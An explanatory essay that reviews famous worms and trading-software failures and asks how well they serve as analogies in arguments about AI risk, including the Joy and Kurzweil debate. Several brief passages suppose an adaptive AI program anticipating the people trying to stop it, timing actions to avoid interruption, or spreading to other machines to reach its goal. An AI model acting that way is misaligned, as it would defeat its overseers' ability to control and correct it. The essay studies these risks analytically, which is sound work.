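# Computer Worms and Runaway Software as Evidence in Arguments about AI Risk

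## What happened in the episodes that are cited?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. Students, criminals and governments have all released worms, and a few spread much further than anyone could control. Automated trading software also got out of control on US financial markets in 2010 and 2012. People on both sides of the debate about AI risk keep citing the same small set of these cases. Those who warn about AI emphasise that the software did harm faster than people could react, while sceptics emphasise that the harm stopped each time and the network or the market survived. *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, published by Gizmodo in 2013, combined the two views. It treated the worm of 1988 and the market crash of 2010 as signs of worse to come, and predicted that an early AI disaster would be "containable.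 But just barely."

Like a worm, a virus copies itself, but it does so by attaching to other files, so somebody has to run or open the host file. Writers use the two terms loosely. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, called the 1988 program a virus "in deference to popular use", while granting that it is sometimes called a worm in technical accounts. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, argued for "worm" because the program ran on its own and needed no host. Many writers on AI use "virus" for both. An exploit is a method that uses a particular software flaw to gain control of a machine, and a patch is a software update that removes the flaw. A kill switch is a condition that makes a program stop itself. A circuit breaker, a related mechanism on exchanges, is a preset rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far.

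### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. As far as anyone could tell from the code, it was meant to get onto as many machines as possible and stay hidden. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who took part in the response, found no instructions to damage anything and no mechanism to stop the spread.

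The worm could break into a computer in four ways. It exploited a debugging feature in a common mail program, overflowed the input buffer of a program for looking up users, guessed passwords, and took advantage of machines that let each other's users log in without a password. Its password guesses came from account names, a built-in list of 432 words and then the machine's own dictionary. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with the Berkeley version of Unix.

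The trouble came from copies accumulating on the same machine. Each copy was supposed to check for others there, and one of any pair would then quit. But the copy due to quit kept running until it was well into its password guessing, and one copy in seven skipped the check and became, in Spafford's word, "immortal". He thought these immortal copies were probably the main reason that machines became overloaded. Princeton's main computer crashed. At the University of Utah, the load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, reached 100 on a type of machine where it normally stays below 10 in the off-hours.

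According to Spafford's chronology, the program was running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. Eastern time, and staff at Stanford noticed it at 9. By early morning it had infected thousands of machines. It destroyed no files, and GAO found that almost all of the cost was lost computing and staff time. Nobody made an official estimate of the total, but a Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million.

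An improvised group of university programmers ended the outbreak. The Berkeley group released a first set of countermeasures by about 5 a.m., and that evening people at Purdue confirmed that creating a directory with a certain name blocked infection. Spreading the news was harder than finding the fix. Many sites had disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, which also kept them from receiving advice over it, and a warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. didn't reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Even so, most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

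### SQL Slammer, 2003

Nobody has claimed authorship of Slammer, and its purpose is unknown. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives the best technical account. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Once on a machine, it only sent copies of itself to random internet addresses as fast as the connection allowed, and it had no instructions to steal or delete data.

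The worm's author made two errors in the random-number routine, so any single copy would cycle through only part of the internet's addresses. This barely mattered, because so many copies started from different points. The harm came from the volume of traffic, which clogged connections and crashed network equipment.

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first analysis by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, one infected machine would become 65,536 after sixteen doublings, in under two and a half minutes. The worm reached its top scanning rate of more than 55 million probes a second after about three minutes, and then its own traffic began to slow it down. Within ten minutes it had infected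 more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. The number of machines infected by the Code Red worm of 2001 took 37 minutes to double. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, whereas Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply.

The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash-machine network went down, and the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, failed.

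Slammer stopped spreading largely because it had already infected nearly every susceptible machine. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the type of traffic it used, which cleared the congestion, but Moore and colleagues stress that this came too late to limit the spread. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw the previous summer. Slammer was also easy to filter, since it used a channel that carried little else of importance. If it had used the channel for web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

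### Stuxnet, found in 2010

Security researchers found Stuxnet in June 2010. Unlike the programs in the other episodes, it was built to break one particular set of machines, the centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It searched for Siemens industrial controllers configured like the ones at the plant, altered the speed of the centrifuges they drove, and showed the operators normal-looking readings in the meantime. Gizmodo attributes Stuxnet to the United States, while press investigations have pointed to the US and Israel together. Neither government has formally acknowledged it.

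It also got out, which its makers presumably did not want. It travelled on USB sticks and across local networks, using several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, and turned up on tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. On those it mostly sat idle. (Whether such selectiveness counts as adapting depends on what one means by the word.)

The Stuxnet attack took months. Outside analysts have estimated that it ruined about a thousand centrifuges, though Iran has never published a count. Antivirus companies then analyzed the code, and Microsoft patched the flaws it used. The worm also had a deliberate kill switch, an expiry date of 24 June 2012, after which copies stopped spreading.

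### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a market fall and partial recovery within minutes, driven largely by automated trading. The May 2010 flash crash did not involve a worm or any other program breaking into a system. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities. Its summary is also in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

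A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm whose only rule was to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On a calm day, this is a reasonable way to avoid flooding the market, because high volume normally means there are plenty of buyers.

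On 6 May investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and high trading volume no longer meant that there were buyers willing to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first batches and then began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The algorithm counted these trades as volume and sold faster, finishing the sale in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company, which used some manual trading and took price and time into account, needed more than five hours for its first 75,000 contracts.

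The sale began at 2:32 p.m. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent. The Dow Jones index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Most of that value came back, and the Dow closed 348 points lower, so the $1 trillion figure is a poor measure of the damage. Some investors who sold at the bottom lost money, and a small fraction of trades went through at absurd prices, as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 of the most extreme of these trades.

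The fall in the futures market ended at 2:45:28, when a safety rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The pause was meant to let buyers come back, and they did. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, reported that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and climbed to 1097 within three minutes. The selling algorithm kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

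Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices dropped, which removed so many buyers at once that some individual shares had no real bids left. Prices for those shares were sensible again by about 3 p.m., after people had checked their data and resumed trading. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered.

Several market participants disputed the official staff account, telling Euromoney in *Securities trading* that the mutual fund's sale did not cause the crash. Even in the staff account, the market was already falling and short of buyers when the sale took place, so "the algorithm caused the crash" is too simple a summary of it.

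### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large US stock broker. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually detailed history of how the router failed.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no second person checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag on that server switched Power Peg back on.

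Power Peg had originally used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in the code in 2005 and had not retested Power Peg afterward. So the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but nobody acted on them because the messages were not designed as alerts. In an early attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

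Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning). Getting out of these cost it more than $460 million and, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), brought it to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight's staff, not an automatic limit, eventually stopped the orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

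### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

The two worms of 2017 both used powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April 2017, and both worms were out within two months. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) call the two worms plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

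In May, WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded a ransom. It ran for about seven hours. The program contained a kill switch, apparently by accident. Each copy looked up a meaningless web address and quit if it got a response. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address in the code and registered it so that he could track the infection, which stopped the worm. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion.

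NotPetya, in June, looked like ransomware but destroyed data. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, and it entered through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It then spread through the internal networks of multinational companies that did business there, often within hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $10 billion in damage, and think that modest changes could have made either worm far worse. They acknowledge that the evidence for such numbers is fragmentary. NotPetya spread through the networks it could reach, and the companies rebuilt their systems; no single event ended it.

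| Episode | Speed | Damage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Thousands of machines overnight | $100,000 to $10 million, mostly staff time | Volunteers' fixes, in about two days |
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | At least 75,000 machines; outages at airlines, banks and a 911 service | Ran out of targets; filters then cleared the traffic |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Months | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Exposure, patches and a built-in end date |
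| Flash crash, 2010 | Over 5% in four and a half minutes | About $1 trillion on paper, mostly regained; over 20,000 trades cancelled | Automatic five-second pause in futures; buyers' return in shares |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Knight's staff, after a failed repair |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Stopped after seven hours | About $1 billion | Accidental kill switch |
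| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours within a company's network | About $10 billion | Ran out of reachable machines; companies rebuilt |

### Errors in the retellings

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had worms running years before Morris wrote his, and two of them, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, published an account in 1982. The most common mistake is to call Morris's program the first worm, as Gizmodo does. The PARC worms moved between machines to do useful work and did not break into anything. Their makers took the name from the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Spafford adds that the PARC programs were the first that anyone called worms, but that other self-replicating programs had run on networks before them. Viruses also existed before 1988, and he mentions one that a student at Texas A&M wrote in early 1982.

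GAO contributed to the confusion by describing the Morris program as the first to spread over a network automatically, though it was comparing the program with earlier viruses, mostly on personal computers. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* more safely describes it as "the first major network-wide attack on computer systems".

Nobody counted the 6,000 machines that the worm is said to have infected. GAO traced the figure to press accounts. Someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had estimated that the worm infected 10 percent of the machines there, and others applied that share to the whole internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. But MIT was not typical, since sites differed in how many of their machines the worm could run on. The Harvard researcher who made the cost estimate had asked users across the network and arrived at 1,000 to 3,000 infected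 machines. Spafford's remark that the worm affected under 5 percent of machines also implies a total of fewer than 3,000. The higher number is probably still repeated because GAO included it, with a "reportedly", in the summary at the front of its report and did not explain the doubts about it until page 17.

Gizmodo's estimate of the damage, $10,000 to $100,000, is by contrast too low. The Harvard range starts at $100,000, and two government laboratories alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000.

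Accounts of the flash crash also contain errors. Gizmodo dates it to 5 May, a day early, and says the Dow fell over 1,000 points in about five minutes. The drop was slightly under 1,000 points, measured from the previous day's close. According to MarketWatch, the main indices were already down more than 4 percent before the sudden fall began, and they then lost another 5 to 6 percent. A good deal of the drop therefore came from ordinary losses earlier in the day. Gizmodo also calls it the biggest one-day point decline, and CNNMoney calls it "the largest one-day drop on record". Those descriptions can only be true of the fall within the day. The Dow closed 348 points down, and it had closed 777 points down on a single day in September 2008.

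Knight's loss is reported as both $440 million and $460 million. Knight announced the lower figure the day after the accident, and the SEC found the higher one a year later. The SEC's figure is the better one to use. The SEC made a smaller slip in its press announcement, where it wrote that the router sent more than 4 million orders. In its formal findings, it gave 4 million as the number of completed trades and described the number of orders only as "millions".

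These slips do little harm to anyone's argument. The story about Morris's motive matters more, because Gizmodo draws a moral from it. Gizmodo says he wanted to measure the size of the internet and lost control of the program, and concludes that accidents happen "despite our best intentions". Spafford, writing before the trial, when Morris had made no public statement, called the motive a mystery and was puzzled that so many people claimed to know it. From the code, he thought it unlikely that Morris had started the worm by accident or had meant it to stay small. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 said he aimed to expose weak security on computer networks with a worm that was supposed to take up little of each machine's time. If that is right, Morris spread the worm deliberately and overloaded the machines by accident.

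## What separates fixed from adaptive behaviour, and did any of these programs adapt?

In all of these episodes the software could do only what somebody had written into it. Unmitigated Risk, a computer security blog, compares the Morris worm with current AI agents and notes that the agents "aren't just following predetermined scripts". It still draws the parallel because both the worm and the agents can act in ways their makers never envisioned. This similarity may be enough to support some conclusions but not others, and deciding which requires a clearer idea of what a program that follows a script cannot do.

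A program's behaviour is fixed if its author chose all its methods of spreading or acting in advance, even if the program reacts to inputs. Its behaviour is adaptive if the program works out new methods while running, in response to what it encounters. Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily adaptive. The Morris worm overloaded machines in a way that Morris probably didn't intend, by carrying out its instructions exactly.

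### A scale from fixed to adaptive

| Level | What the program can do | Example | Who works out new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use one fixed method | SQL Slammer | Nobody |
| 2 | Try several fixed methods in turn | Morris worm | Nobody |
| 3 | Change its appearance, but not what it does | Polymorphic viruses | Nobody |
| 4 | React to inputs by fixed rules | The selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash | Nobody |
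| 5 | Receive updates from its authors | Conficker | Its human authors |
| 6 | Devise new methods while running | Darwin Gödel Machine | The program |
| 7 | Also anticipate the people trying to stop it | None of the programs in these episodes | The program |

Slammer sent the same packet to every address it tried. The Morris worm had four ways into a computer, so a site that had closed one could still be infected through another, but the worm could not develop new ones. Once the volunteers had found a way to block infection, no copy could search for a way around the block.

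Viruses that alter their own code seem closer to adapting. Early antivirus software recognised a virus by a run of bytes found in every copy. Virus writers then encrypted the body of the virus with a different key each time, which left only a short decryption routine for scanners to find. Around 1990 they began to produce "polymorphic" viruses, which also varied that routine by swapping in equivalent instructions and adding others that did nothing. Antivirus companies responded with scanners that ran a suspect file inside a simulated computer until the virus had decrypted itself, then examined the result. Later "metamorphic" viruses rewrote their whole body with each copy, but every copy still did the same things. Roughly nine-tenths of the code in one of them, Simile, which appeared in 2002, was for this rewriting.

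The selling algorithm in the flash crash changed its pace from minute to minute as trading volume changed, just as a thermostat reacts to temperature. When volume became a misleading guide, the algorithm could not detect this and had no other rule to switch to.

None of the programs in the famous episodes devised its own methods. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes one that does, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This 2025 research system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. People set the tasks but don't write the changes. In 2026, researchers also ran experiments with worms that adapted as they spread.

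Anticipating an opponent is a further ability, and a program can have it within narrow limits. A chess program, for example, works out its opponent's best replies before it moves. Boudry points out that chess programs are now far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. He takes this as evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate or survive. The example supports that much, but a chess program considers only chess moves, while an agent with access to a computer network has many more options, some of which could affect the people supervising it.

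A program's behaviour is fixed if somebody who had studied the whole program could list in advance every method it would use, and adaptive if nobody could. The list for Slammer would contain one method. Nobody could write the list for an agent built on a large language model, including the company that trained the model. Whether the program's code changes is a poor test, because a metamorphic virus constantly rewrites itself without ever doing anything new, while the file that holds an AI model usually stays the same as the model runs, even if the model works out an attack that nobody has tried before. Some programs will fall in between, so the border between reacting by rule and devising a method is somewhat blurred.

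Evolution is also hard to place on the scale. Boudry cites Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves inside a closed digital environment and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races emerged even though nobody chose which programs survived. No single program learned anything, but copying produced variants, and the variants that reproduced best took over, so the population acquired methods that its earlier members had lacked. Worms that made copying errors could in principle evolve in the same way, although a random change to a program is far more likely to break it than to improve it. There is no sign that any of the worms in the cited episodes did so.

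### Did Stuxnet adapt?

Stuxnet is the strongest candidate for adaptive behaviour among these programs. People who warn about superintelligent AI have described Stuxnet as code that modelled its surroundings, adapted to them, and pursued a long plan against the Iranian centrifuges while the operators saw false readings. Two detailed technical studies make it possible to check this description.

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the security company's analysis of the code, describes a program that made many checks. On a new machine, it checked the Windows version and chose between two exploits for gaining full control, one for Windows XP and 2000 and the other for later versions. On 64-bit machines it quit. It looked for about ten antivirus products and had a hiding place prepared for most of them. When it reached an industrial controller, it looked for at least 33 frequency converters, devices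 that set the speed of motors, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It carried sabotage code for each make and installed the version for the more common one.

After that, the code on the controller moved through a series of numbered states. First it monitored the motors, which were expected to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, and counted their signals up to a preset total, which took nearly 13 days at the expected rate. It then waited two hours, sent commands that changed the motors' speed, reset its variables and began counting again. If something went wrong, it waited five hours.

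Stuxnet's modelling of its environment, if it can be called that, was mostly done before the program ran. Its programmers knew what equipment the plant used and wrote the code to look for it. Symantec found that they had put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself, probably because the target computers had no internet connection. The list of methods was long but finite, and Symantec's analysts more or less wrote it out, function by function.

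*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives stronger evidence because it covers how the attack changed over several years. Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, found two quite different attacks in the code. The older one, from 2007 or earlier, closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and stressed their rotors. Meanwhile, it replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop. It also monitored the condition of the centrifuges closely and stopped before the damage became obvious.

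This first attack reacted to more of its surroundings than anything else in Stuxnet, but according to Langner, almost any change to the plant's configuration would have made it useless. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group and their arrangement. Stuxnet had no way to detect the new layout and revise its attack, as an adaptive program might have done.

In 2009 Stuxnet's makers, rather than the program itself, changed how it attacked. The new attack ran the centrifuge rotors too fast for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed. The makers also added new ways of spreading. Langner doesn't know why they switched. He suggests that the first attack may have achieved nothing or that somebody wanted to try something new, and he suspects that different people had taken over the operation.

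Symantec's samples also suggest that the worm did not adapt. By February 2011 the company had collected 3,280 of them, no two identical, because each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through. But they all belonged to three versions, which the worm's developers had compiled in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. If the copies had been changing their own methods, Symantec should have found many more versions. It thought a fourth version probably existed, because it had found a driver file that matched none of the three, but that file also looked like the developers' work.

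Stuxnet's developers could send it updates through two command servers, and copies on the same local network could pass newer versions to one another. In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked connections to the servers. Langner writes that Stuxnet was on its own from then on. It could still carry out its routines, but its developers could no longer monitor or change the campaign.

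The two studies disagree about how Stuxnet produced the false readings. Symantec reports that it recorded normal motor speeds and played them back to the monitoring software during the sabotage. Langner calls it a common misconception that the rotor-speed attack did this. He says the attack suspended the plant's own control program, so the speeds stored in the controller stopped updating and the display kept showing the last normal values. He adds that the small controller involved couldn't have run the replay used in the earlier attack. That may not refute Symantec, which describes a playback on the Windows computer, not on the controller. In both accounts, Stuxnet's programmers had arranged the deception beforehand.

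The Stuxnet operation as a whole can fairly be called adaptive, but the program cannot. Stuxnet does show that software with fixed behaviour can be selective, patient and deceptive if its makers prepare it well enough. Somebody could reasonably find that alarming and argue that an adaptive program could do more, but that argument needs evidence from programs that do adapt.

### Conficker and the people behind it

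People who doubt that anyone could switch off a dangerous AI often make the broader claim that malware in general adapts and persists. The Conficker worm is probably the best case for it. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Each copy generated a different list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for new instructions. Conficker's creators had to register only one address to reach every copy that could connect.

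Security companies and researchers worked out how Conficker generated its lists of addresses and began registering or blocking them in advance. In March 2009 the worm's developers released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also fetch updates directly from other infected machines. An earlier update had enabled the worm to spread on USB sticks and guess the passwords of shared folders. The developers also followed the technical literature. They used a very new cryptographic function, MD6, to check that updates were genuine, and after researchers found a flaw in its published code, the next version of Conficker included the correction.

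Each copy of the worm behaved in a fixed way between updates, though to someone defending a network the worm would have looked as if it learned from its setbacks. Updates came weeks or months apart because people had to write them. The adaptation also depended on a working connection between the authors and the copies, which is why both sides fought over the address lists.

A program can survive for a very long time without adapting if enough people leave their computers unpatched. Conficker kept turning up for years after its creators stopped releasing new versions, because many computers still had the flaw it exploited. Symantec observed that worms like Stuxnet also typically keep spreading through unpatched machines.

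Sceptics also appeal to the history of malware. Boudry argues that a hacker with a new virus gains a temporary advantage, that defenders catch up long before the virus has infected every computer, and that decades of this arms race have produced nothing truly catastrophic. He mentions that some viruses mutate their own code, but this adds little to his case because the mutations mainly changed the viruses' appearance. The hackers are better evidence, because they have adapted all along and defenders have mostly coped. But defenders have little experience with a program whose every copy can adapt without contact with its author.

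### How arguments from analogy work

Both sides in these disputes argue by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. In arguments about AI, the source is a worm or a trading program and the target is some future AI system. The further feature is whatever the writer wants to carry over, such as spreading too fast for anyone to react.

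Counting the similarities doesn't settle whether such an argument is good. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" between swans shares its formal properties with the relation "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy, and her distinction helps show what goes wrong here. Horizontal relations are similarities between the source and the target, such as the fact that Slammer and an AI agent are both software. Vertical relations connect features within the source or within the target, such as Slammer's small size and its speed.

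Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument. The source and target must share observable features. The vertical relations must be causal, linking the shared features to the feature one wants to carry over. And the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. For example, physicists once compared heat to a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

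According to the encyclopedia, all three conditions are too strict. Mathematicians make good use of analogies that involve neither observable features nor causes. Benjamin Franklin rightly predicted that metal points would attract lightning from twelve resemblances between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those resemblances and the attraction. Which properties count as essential depends on the conclusion. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, yet a proof about the largest rectangle with a given perimeter can still be a good guide to the largest box with a given surface area.

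Paul Bartha's 2010 theory deals with this by starting from the conclusion. Bartha first requires a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. This connection, which he calls the prior association, identifies the features of the source that the argument depends on. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target. If the target is known to lack one of those features, that is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails. Other differences can be ignored, even striking ones.

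A difference between the things compared can also strengthen or weaken an argument by analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and some scientists have argued from this that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is colder than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But the analogy gives better support to the idea of life on the warmer, ancient Mars, because cold works against life.

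People disagree about whether analogies belong in debates about AI at all. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review *AI is Like…* covers 55 of them in five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports that Maas considers none of the common terms for AI strictly right or wrong, but warns that the choice between them could shape policy. Some critics want far fewer analogies and more arguments from detailed models of how AI systems work. Their main complaint is that people pick the comparison that suits them. This certainly applies to worms. Slammer is famous because it spread so widely, but to estimate how often self-copying software spreads out of control, one would also have to count the many worms and viruses that failed to spread.

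*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between AI and dangerous germs are more compelling than the similarities. Germs attack living bodies, which researchers understand increasingly well, while an AI system could also attack computers, institutions and infrastructure. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that such a general verdict makes no sense, because an analogy is good or bad depending on whether the point at issue relies on a similarity or a difference. He wrote that he and the essay's author are extremely similar in cardiovascular physiology and probably quite different in their taste in films. The author replied that careful people may reason like this, but that in practice most comparisons between AI and germs are sloppy and mislead the public.

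Byrnes's objection is close to Bartha's theory and seems right about how to judge an argument. The author's reply is about how people actually use analogies, and it may also be right. Together they suggest judging each use of the worm stories separately, according to what it is meant to establish. According to the encyclopedia, an analogy can make an idea worth investigating without making it probable. Slammer is enough reason to take seriously the idea that an AI system might spread faster than anyone could respond, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

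### A test for the anecdotes

The difference between fixed and adaptive behaviour is only a problem for an argument if the argument depends on it. Bartha's theory suggests three questions to ask about any conclusion that somebody draws from these episodes:

1. Which feature of the episode does the conclusion rest on?
2. Does that feature depend on the program's behaviour being fixed?
3. Would adaptation strengthen, weaken or reverse the conclusion?

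The first question is about the prior association, and the second is about any critical disanalogy. The third covers cases like Mars, where it matters whether a difference strengthens or weakens the argument.

In an invented example, a school has a program that prints the next day's timetable every evening. One Friday a fault makes it print the same page over and over. Nobody is in the building to stop it, so it prints until the paper runs out during the night. On Monday the caretaker finds 500 timetables on the floor.

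After an empty paper tray ended a program's runaway printing, one teacher concludes that runaway software is nothing to worry about because it stops when it runs out of supplies. But the printing ended because the program was fixed. It could send pages to only one printer and had no other method when that printer stopped. An adaptive program designed to get its pages printed might find the printer in the next room or order more paper from the school's supplier. Adaptation therefore weakens her conclusion, and could even reverse it if running out of paper prompts the program to start using other machines.

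Another teacher concludes that a fault on a Friday evening can go unnoticed until Monday. His conclusion depends on the building being empty at weekends, so it also applies to an adaptive program. It becomes stronger if the program could work out that weekends are a good time to avoid being interrupted.

Adaptation doesn't always make things worse. Suppose somebody concludes from the same weekend that faulty software will use up whatever it has access to. That conclusion rests on a program that kept printing long after the timetable had stopped being useful, because it couldn't compare what it was doing with what the school wanted. A more flexible program might make that comparison and stop after one page, or it might carry on anyway if its goal was to print as many pages as possible. The test shows that the conclusion can't be applied unchanged to an adaptive program, but we would need to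 know the program's goal to predict what it would do instead.

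## How did Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil draw opposite lessons from computer viruses?

In 2000 the American technologists Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil disagreed in print about machines that copy themselves, and both drew on the history of computer networks. Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that runaway copying on networks was a mild version of something far more dangerous. Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machines would overtake human intelligence, thought it showed that people could keep such dangers under control.

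In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in Wired, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). He thought these were more dangerous than bombs because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one robot, engineered germ or molecule-sized machine could turn into many. In the most extreme case, known as "gray goo", tiny machines would replicate until they had destroyed all other life. Joy added that nobody would need rare materials or large facilities, so one person with the right knowledge could cause a disaster, on purpose or by accident.

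Joy contrasted the new replicators with computer networks, which he had worked on for 25 years and where he knew copying could get out of control. He wrote that copying on a network "can be a nuisance" and at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, whereas the new replicators could do serious damage in the physical world. The Morris worm had spread through systems he helped create. It ran only on the Berkeley version of Unix, which had grown partly out of his own software, and his company, Sun, made one of the two kinds of computer it could infect.

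Joy's contrast has become less convincing because it depends on what people connect to networks, not on whether the programs adapt. Slammer disrupted a 911 service in 2003, and Stuxnet later broke centrifuges, though both worms had fixed behaviour. Joy's "at worst" was too optimistic. This hardly weakens his wider warning, but it makes computer networks a poor example of a safe place for things to replicate.

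Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He didn't believe in technical defences. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the planet. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living things it was meant to protect, as happens in autoimmune disease, and that nobody could build such shields in time.

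### Kurzweil's test case

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, published that October, agreed with much of this. He often defended Joy against people who thought such machines impossible, and he supported narrow bans, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He rejected giving up whole fields, and offered computer viruses as a "test case". He wrote that when viruses first appeared, people feared more sophisticated ones could destroy the networks they infected, but an "immune system" of defences evolved in response and was largely effective. He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks. He took only "a small measure of comfort" from this.

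Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses, unlike germs, don't kill people, but he thought this strengthened his case. Because computer viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and everyone else takes them fairly lightly. If a relaxed defense had been enough against so many attackers, he reasoned, a far more intense one should be able to handle a deadly threat.

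Kurzweil went on using the example for years, with small changes. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (Partisan Review, 2002) records him telling a Boston University conference that defences had "kept pace" with the viruses, and that the response to lethal replicators would be "hundreds of times more intense". In April 2003, about ten weeks after the Slammer worm, he testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In the published version, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he put defences "a step ahead" and replaced his earlier figure of one-tenth of 1 percent with "a small fraction". He conceded that viruses could sometimes threaten lives, since software monitors patients in intensive care and helps to fly planes, but still placed the danger at a "nuisance level".

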